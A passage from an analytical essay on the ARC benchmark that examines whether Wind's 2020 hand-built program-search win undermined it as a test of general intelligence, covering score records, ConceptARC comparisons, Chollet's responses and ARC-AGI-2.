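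Cole and Osman still used hand-written operations, sampling them from DSLs to generate some of their training tasks. They cite Wind's DSL as an inspiration. Their network learned from these examples, so it didn't have to search through chains of operations to find its answers.

### The record from 2020 to 2023

Published figures for the record in this period disagree. Most of the differences disappear if the scores are percentages of 102 test outputs, as the winning score of 20.6 per cent suggests. *ARC Prize 2024* charts the successive highs as 20.6, 28.5, 31.4 and 34.3 per cent, but gives 33 per cent in its text.

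| Published score | Nearest number of outputs out of 102 | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 21 | Wind's program, 2020 |
| 28.5% | 29 | An ensemble of 2020 programs |
| 31.4% | 32 | A larger or better ensemble, such as Hodel's |
| 33% | 34 | MindsAI, around the end of the 2023 contest |
| 34.3% | 35 | MindsAI, by early 2024 |

The match is close but not exact, because 29 out of 102 is 28.4 per cent. On this reading, 33 and 34.3 per cent differ by a single grid. The official contest score of 30 per cent is harder to explain, since *ARC Prize 2024* says that MindsAI reached 33 per cent by the end of the competition. Most likely, the team kept improving its program after the result that counted for the prize. *Awesome ARC* credits Cole with 34 hidden tasks in early 2024, and *ARC-AGI-2*, a paper on the benchmark's successor, also puts the record at around 34 per cent before that year's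 contest.

*ARC Prize 2024* also claims that all the top approaches relied on program search until 2024. That is true of the 2020 winners and apparently of the ensembles, but it doesn't fit MindsAI. The same report says that Cole and Osman were using test-time training in 2023 and that their team held the record at the end of that year. The claim is therefore wrong by a few months, unless their entry also contained a search program, which Cole and Osman don't mention.

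The neural network had only just moved ahead. If the table is right, the record rose by 14 outputs between Wind's win and early 2024, and 11 of those came from running existing programs together.

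## Did hand-built search undermine the benchmark?

Wind's result can be used to argue against ARC, which Chollet had presented as a test of general intelligence.

1. Chollet designed ARC so that a program would need some general intelligence to do well on it.
2. Wind's program solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks without any. It learned nothing as it ran, and Wind himself did not think it brought AGI closer.
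3. That fifth of the tasks therefore does not require general intelligence.
4. The other tasks come from the same author and draw on the same ideas, so a program with more operations and a faster computer might solve many of them too. A much higher score could then mean as little as Wind's did.

The third step is hard to dispute. The fourth is a guess about tasks Wind's program did not solve, and most of the disagreement is about whether that guess is right.

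### What the 49 per cent figure means

The best evidence for the fourth step comes from a later analysis that pooled every submission to the 2020 contest. For 49 per cent of the hidden tasks, at least one team found the answer. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the successful teams mostly used variations of brute-force search.

People at ARC Prize have sometimes described the 49 per cent score as if one system could have achieved it. *ARC Prize 2024* calls it "technically achievable" with basic brute-force search in 2020. Mike Knoop, the entrepreneur who launched ARC Prize with Chollet, went further in their joint talk, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). According to the talk's notes, he said that an ensemble of hand-written DSLs and brute-force search had beaten nearly half the tasks.

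No known ensemble reached the pooled figure, which counts a task as solved if any of about 900 teams got it right in any submission, with three guesses each time. An ensemble gets only three guesses per task in total, chosen without knowing which program to trust. Ensembles of programs from 2020 reached about 31 per cent.

Luck inflates the pooled figure too. If the answer to a task is a single coloured cell, three different guesses from ten colours will include the right one 30 per cent of the time. If 20 teams each guessed this way at random, at least one would almost certainly be right. Few tasks are that easy to guess, so luck probably accounts for only a small part of the 49 per cent.

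The figure is therefore an upper bound on what anyone could have scored by combining that year's entries with perfect judgement. (It isn't an upper bound on search in general, since a better DSL or more computing time could add tasks that nobody solved in 2020.)

Pooling the teams' results doesn't weaken the third step of the argument. If a simple search program solved a task, the task doesn't require general intelligence, whichever team wrote the program. The pooled results give less support to the fourth step, because covering half of the hidden tasks took hundreds of programmers, each guessing which operations the tasks would need, and nobody managed to put that coverage into one program.

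### Solving a task without grasping its concept

Moskvichev and colleagues reran the top two Kaggle programs on ConceptARC, a set of new tasks meant to show what such programs had grasped. A single task can't show this, because a program may solve a counting puzzle without counting, and the original corpus does not systematically include more counting puzzles to check.

They therefore chose 16 concepts and wrote ten tasks for each, with three test inputs per task, for a total of 480 test inputs. They gave these to 415 people, the two Kaggle programs and GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. Each had three guesses per input. The table gives the percentage of test inputs solved for some of the concepts.

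| Concept | People | Wind's program | Runner-up | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 47 | 7 |
| Filled and not filled | 96 | 73 | 43 | 17 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 40 | 13 |
| Move to boundary | 91 | 37 | 30 | 20 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| Average of all 16 | 91 | 51 | 28 | 19 |

Moskvichev and colleagues deliberately made ConceptARC easier, so Wind's program did much better on it than on the hidden tasks. The unevenness of the program's results is more informative than their average. It solved seven of the 30 inputs about copying, so someone who tested it on only one of those seven might have concluded that it could copy objects. People averaged at least 83 per cent on every concept, while GPT-4 scored below 30 per cent on 15 of the 16.

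This is fairly good evidence that Wind's program could solve a task without having the concept behind it. It also supports the case against ARC, because solving a task would then be weak evidence of the ability it was meant to test.

However, a high score on ConceptARC can mislead in the same way. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) describe FairlySymbolic, an evolutionary solver with no neural network. It first solved 37 per cent of the ConceptARC inputs. They then identified operations it lacked and added them, which raised the score to 99.4 per cent, above the human average. They call this unsurprising, since they had built the additions for these tasks. Moskvichev and colleagues had written that good performance across a concept's variations would be strong evidence of understanding. That seems true only if the developer hasn't studied the variations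 first.

Errors also provide evidence. *Fast and flexible* compared 95 people with Wind's program on 40 of the easier training tasks. The people solved 84 per cent on average, and the program solved 57.5 per cent. In one task the solver had to line up a red and a yellow object with a blue one. People who got it wrong mostly kept the right shapes and colours and aligned the objects correctly in one direction. Wind's program stretched some of the shapes, and one shape seemed to wrap around the edge of the grid.

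Moskvichev and colleagues saw the same contrast. In a task that required copying an object into a rectangle, one person copied the object correctly but deleted the original, while the program's answer showed no sign of copying. The person could only have made that mistake by understanding most of the rule.

I give the errors less weight than the uneven scores. Wind's program submitted an answer even when it found no chain that fitted the demonstrations, so a bizarre answer may show only that the search had failed. We can learn little from such an answer about how the program handled the tasks it solved.

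### Chollet's answer, 2020 to 2025

Chollet had warned in 2019 that ARC might be open to unintelligent shortcuts, so he could accept that hand-built search was one. *ARC Prize 2024* traces his first response to a talk in November 2020, six months after the contest, about where research should go next. He argued that blind search could not scale and that learned models should guide the search.

Wind's 142 operations allow about 8.2 trillion chains of length six. If a neural network could pick the ten most promising operations for a task at each step, only a million chains would remain. In the 2024 talk, Chollet compared this to chess, where a good player uses intuition to choose a few moves and calculates only those.

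In the same talk he again distinguished skill from intelligence. He compared skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new places as needed. Calling a finished program intelligent, he said, confuses "the process and its output". He was talking mainly about language models, but the point also applies to Wind's program, because most of its skill came from Wind.

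Knoop applied the distinction directly to brute-force search, which he said shows skill but "is not a demonstration of intelligence". A person looking at an ARC task thinks of a couple of possible rules and checks them, rather than testing millions of programs.

Melanie Mitchell, one of the ConceptARC researchers, had made a similar point in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). She argued that the better someone is at abstraction, the less they need to search, and said she would be disappointed if brute force largely solved ARC.

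The clearest concession came in December 2024 in *ARC Prize 2024*, which Chollet co-wrote. The paper took the 49 per cent figure to mean that a large share of the tasks were too easy to solve by brute force and did not carry "a useful signal" about progress towards AGI. This accepts the third step of the argument and extends it from a fifth of the tasks to about half.

*ARC-AGI-2*, whose first version appeared in May 2025, lists "less brute-forcible" among the new benchmark's goals. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, says that most of the original tasks need only one or two reasoning steps, which is well within reach of a program that searches chains of four operations. Chollet and his co-authors kept the grids and demonstration pairs but gave the new tasks features that such a program handles badly.

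- **Several rules at once.** In one task the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole that matches its shape.
- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** The solver places a series of objects, and the position of each depends on where the last one went.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes on the left or the right according to, say, the colour of their outlines.
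- **Symbols defined within the task.** Small blocks with holes in them act as a key, giving the colour for any shape with the same number of holes.

Without general loops or conditionals, Wind's program could express few rules of this kind.

The new tasks are also harder for people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next benchmark in the series, puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. Still, at least two people solved each task in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets.

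### Does the answer hold up?

Wind's result is a problem for Chollet because it seems to meet Chollet's own standard of developer-aware generalization. Wind had not seen the hidden tasks, although he had received some feedback about them from the leaderboard.

Most of Wind's score apparently came from real generalization to new tasks rather than from that feedback. *ARC-AGI-2* lists his program at 17.0 per cent on the semi-private tasks, which Kaggle never used. That is three or four points below his contest score, but with only 100 tasks, chance alone could explain the difference. ARC Prize also allows two guesses, while Kaggle allowed three.

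Chollet can reply that his definition of intelligence accounts for how much knowledge the developer put in, and Wind put in a lot. I think this is right, but the ARC score doesn't measure that knowledge. A program with five general operations and a program with 142 specialized ones get the same score if they solve the same tasks. On this view, Wind's win doesn't refute Chollet's definition, but it shows that the ARC score leaves out part of it.

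ARC Prize has since tried to narrow the gap by plotting scores against cost per task. This does not help much against hand-built search, which is cheap. Wind's program ran on an ordinary Kaggle machine, while a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88 per cent at an estimated $20,000. If heavy computation makes a method unintelligent, the complaint applies more strongly to o3 than to Wind's program.

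The solver that Chollet sketched in 2019 searched for programs in a DSL. In the 2024 talk he said he had predicted that program synthesis would win the first contest, and that all the winning entries used it. He therefore counted the same result both as a successful prediction and as a sign that the tasks were too easy, and there is some tension between the two.

The two are compatible. Chollet's sketch included reusing pieces of earlier solutions, which Wind's program did not do, and program synthesis could be the right general approach even if its crudest version is a dead end. Chollet's 2019 claim was also about what a human-level ARC solver would imply, and 20 per cent was far below human level. But if only a near-human score is meaningful, the benchmark could not measure progress below that level, where every score fell until late 2024.

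Chollet mostly did not move the goalposts by redesigning the test. He had announced in 2019 that he planned to add tasks to close off shortcuts, and he began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. He also had a reason for discounting the solved tasks beyond the fact that a machine had solved them. The accusation would be fair if he had discounted every task that any program could solve.

The delay is harder to defend. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, almost five years after Wind's win. In the meantime, ARC Prize ran its 2024 contest, with more than $1 million in prizes, on the same 100 hidden tasks. Knoop said in the October talk that keeping those tasks private increased confidence that a record score was "true progress". The record was then between 40 and 50 per cent, within the range that he and Chollet both said brute force could reach. The main prize, however, required 85 per cent, well above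 that range.

Mitchell suggested the more thorough remedy of continually changing the hidden tasks. She worried about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. A new fixed set postpones that problem, because developers can start adapting to it as soon as the contest opens.

### How hand-built search fared later

If the fourth step were right, scores should have kept rising as hand-built programs improved, and for a while they did. Chollet said in October 2024 that refined versions of the 2020 approach had solved 36 per cent of the hidden tasks, and *ARC Prize 2024* credits Agnis Liukis with 40 per cent by the end of that year's contest. Liukis's score is about twice Wind's and closer to the pooled 49 per cent from 2020. The best entry in 2024, from MindsAI, scored 55.5 per cent with a neural network.

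On ARC-AGI-2, Wind's program scored 1.6 per cent. In the same table, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent and its o1-pro scored 0.9. *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything under 5 per cent as noise. Because nearly every system scored very low, these results couldn't show that the redesigned tasks were especially resistant to brute force.

FairlySymbolic, a solver from November 2026, gives a better idea of where the difficulty lies. Each candidate solution has three parts that evolve together: a way of dividing the grid into objects, a program that acts on those objects, and a way of drawing the result. Given about an hour and two guesses per task, it solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Wind's program solved 160, but it had three guesses per task, and Wind had studied 100 of the evaluation tasks beforehand. On the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, FairlySymbolic solved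 3 of 120 tasks.

More time helped the solver little. When Favole and colleagues raised the time limit from 14 to 64 minutes, it found programs that fitted the demonstrations for 18 more ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, but solved only seven more. On ARC-AGI-2, it found such programs for three more tasks but solved no additional tasks.

Longer programs were also less reliable. On the training tasks, 95 per cent of the one-rule programs that fitted the demonstrations also got the test right, compared with 47 per cent of those with four or more rules. Favole and colleagues point out that harder tasks may simply need longer programs. Still, the pattern is consistent with the false fits that Wind's program produced, and it suggests that a faster computer would not be enough even if it could overcome the combinatorial explosion.

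Some symbolic programs have done better. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that AlexNot scored 13.3 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set. AlexNot also has no neural network, and it uses about 30 seconds of processor time per task. It uses hand-written pattern-matchers to guide its search for programs that describe the data compactly. A combination of AlexNot and NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent, scored 31.5 per cent on the contest leaderboard.

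AlexNot is evidence against the claim that symbolic search failed completely on ARC-AGI-2. But its search is guided, so it fits Chollet's view that search needs guidance, although he had expected a network to learn that guidance and AlexNot's was written by hand.

Others have used a language model to guide the search. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the first programs in a fixed DSL and a genetic algorithm then continues the search. Favole and colleagues report that the model solved two of 60 public tasks by itself and that the genetic search solved four more.

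Frontier models have since far surpassed all of these. The o3 preview reached 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Small offline systems have also caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

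The frontier scores bear out Chollet's bet that learning would take machines much further on these puzzles than hand-written operations and blind search, but they don't settle whether a high score requires general intelligence. Someone who doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra has general intelligence can repeat the 2020 argument about Wind's program and conclude that ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require it either, while someone who thinks the model does have it will count the same score as a success for the benchmark. Deciding between them would require evidence from outside ARC about what the model can do, and Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody had yet established how well ARC scores predict anything else.
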